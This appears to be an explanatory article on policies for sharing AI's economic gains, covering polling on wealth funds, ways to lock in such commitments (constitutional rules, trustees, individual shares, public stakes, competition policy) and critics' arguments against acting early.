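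The margin of error is 2.8 percentage points for the full sample and about 4 for each half, so the five-point difference could be due to chance. More importantly, only 21% of the first group *strongly* supported the idea. The question offered no "unsure" option and mentioned no costs. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 59% of Republicans supported the idea when the question left out Sanders's name and 48% did when his name was included.

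Wording and context matter a great deal here. When Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 voters in February 2025 about a federal wealth fund, without mentioning AI, 36% were in favour, 37% were against and 27% were unsure.

A much larger survey tested how well support holds up against criticism. CSAIP, a group that campaigns for sharing AI's gains, asked 56,000 people about 79 economic policies after showing them short arguments on both sides. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (CSAIP, 2026) reports that 61 of the policies still had more supporters than opponents, but job and training policies did significantly better than taxes, income support or public ownership. Voters therefore seem to prefer the measures that would help least if AI could do nearly all work.

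### Ways to make a promise hard to undo

A government that wants its promise to last can make it harder to reverse, but this also makes mistakes harder to correct. The table compares five approaches.

| Approach | How someone could undo it | Cost if AI changes little | Weakness if AI does nearly all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rule | Pass another amendment | Ties up money that other programmes need | Works only if officials and courts obey it |
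| Independent trustees | Get the trustees to agree | Unelected people control money with no clear use | Owners could bribe or pressure a small group |
| Property in each person's name | Take it from every household | Much of the money goes to people who didn't need it | Companies could issue new shares or move profits elsewhere |
| Early transfer of shares to a public fund | Pass a law to sell or redirect the fund | The public loses if the shares fall | The government still controls the income |
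| Competition policy | Approve mergers or stop enforcing the law | Small, unless large companies are more efficient | Gives no income to people without capital |

**Constitutional rules** protect only what they cover, and Alaska's don't cover the dividend. Changing the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a promise would be very secure there but extremely hard to add. Opponents of redistribution can use constitutional rules too, as California's new barrier to wealth taxes shows.

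Trustees can hold a company or government to its word, but they may be stuck with an outdated purpose. In 1851 Bryan Mullanphy, a former mayor of St Louis, left a third of his estate to help poor travellers on their way to settle the American West. The trust still had money long after the wagon trains had stopped. A trust for people who lose work to AI could have the same problem if few people lose their jobs, so its founders should name a second use for the money.

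Individual property has an unusual legal advantage. If every household owned shares, the constitutional protection of property that opponents invoke against S. 4825 would work in the public's favour. Attacking that protection would also be risky for AI's owners, because their own fortunes depend on it. The shares would need rules against dilution, because a company could otherwise make them worthless without taking any away.

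Early transfers are a form of insurance, because a government that waited might have to negotiate with far more powerful owners. But if the government bought the 5% stake considered earlier and AI businesses lost half their value, the public would lose $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per American. Even if AI succeeded, the stake wouldn't necessarily be a bargain, because today's share prices already reflect investors' hopes of large gains.

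**Competition policy** would probably do the least harm if it turned out to be a mistake, since low prices are useful whatever AI does to jobs. The Collective Intelligence Project notes that governments have defeated powerful companies before. The United States broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue peaked at just under 2% of American GDP, and Britain took over the East India Company, which had its own armies. This history weakens the claim that AI's owners could ignore a government. But more competition would also reduce payments under a windfall clause.

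### The case against acting early

Critics argue that governments would be accepting a certain economic loss now to prevent a danger that may never arrive. If early taxes and ownership rules cut growth from 2% to 1.5% a year, average income after 20 years would be about 9% lower than it would otherwise have been, whether or not AI had taken anyone's job. R Street, a free-market think tank, makes this case against Sanders's bill in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*. It argues that oil is already in the ground but AI systems have to be built, so seizing part of them discourages companies from building more.

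The bill takes new shares, which cost the company no cash, so R Street weakens its case by describing the bill as a tax on gross receipts that would take cash from unprofitable companies. Investors would still expect a smaller part of future profit, so R Street's basic point about incentives holds.

The think tank's political objections are stronger. A president whose voters expected a dividend would want AI companies to do well just before an election, and might push them into short-sighted decisions. Lenders might also expect the government to rescue companies it partly owned, and so lend less carefully. The bill rules out bailouts, but the US government had also said it didn't guarantee the debts of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and it rescued them in 2008.

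Early action could also lock in the wrong companies. A government fund that bought the leading internet firms in 1999 would have held AOL and Yahoo but missed Google, which was still private, and Facebook, which didn't exist. The government would then have had a financial reason to protect the older firms from the newer ones. A fund that holds small stakes across the whole market largely avoids this problem.

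The worry that early action would give the state too much power is harder to answer. A government that controlled the most capable AI and received most of the income from it could stop needing its citizens, just as private owners could. Saudi Arabia's rulers are the state, and that didn't make their payments any more permanent. This risk is a good reason to prefer holdings in people's own names, or several independent funds, to one national fund that politicians control.

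Some preparation would be useful under almost any forecast. In the Kent Clark Center's *Sovereign Wealth Funds*, a survey of economists, John Campbell of Harvard argued that the government should use its revenue to pay down the national debt, because private American markets have no shortage of capital. Lower debt would also let the government borrow more in a crisis, including one caused by AI. But if AI had concentrated most of the country's wealth by then, the government would be borrowing largely from the owners it was reluctant to tax.
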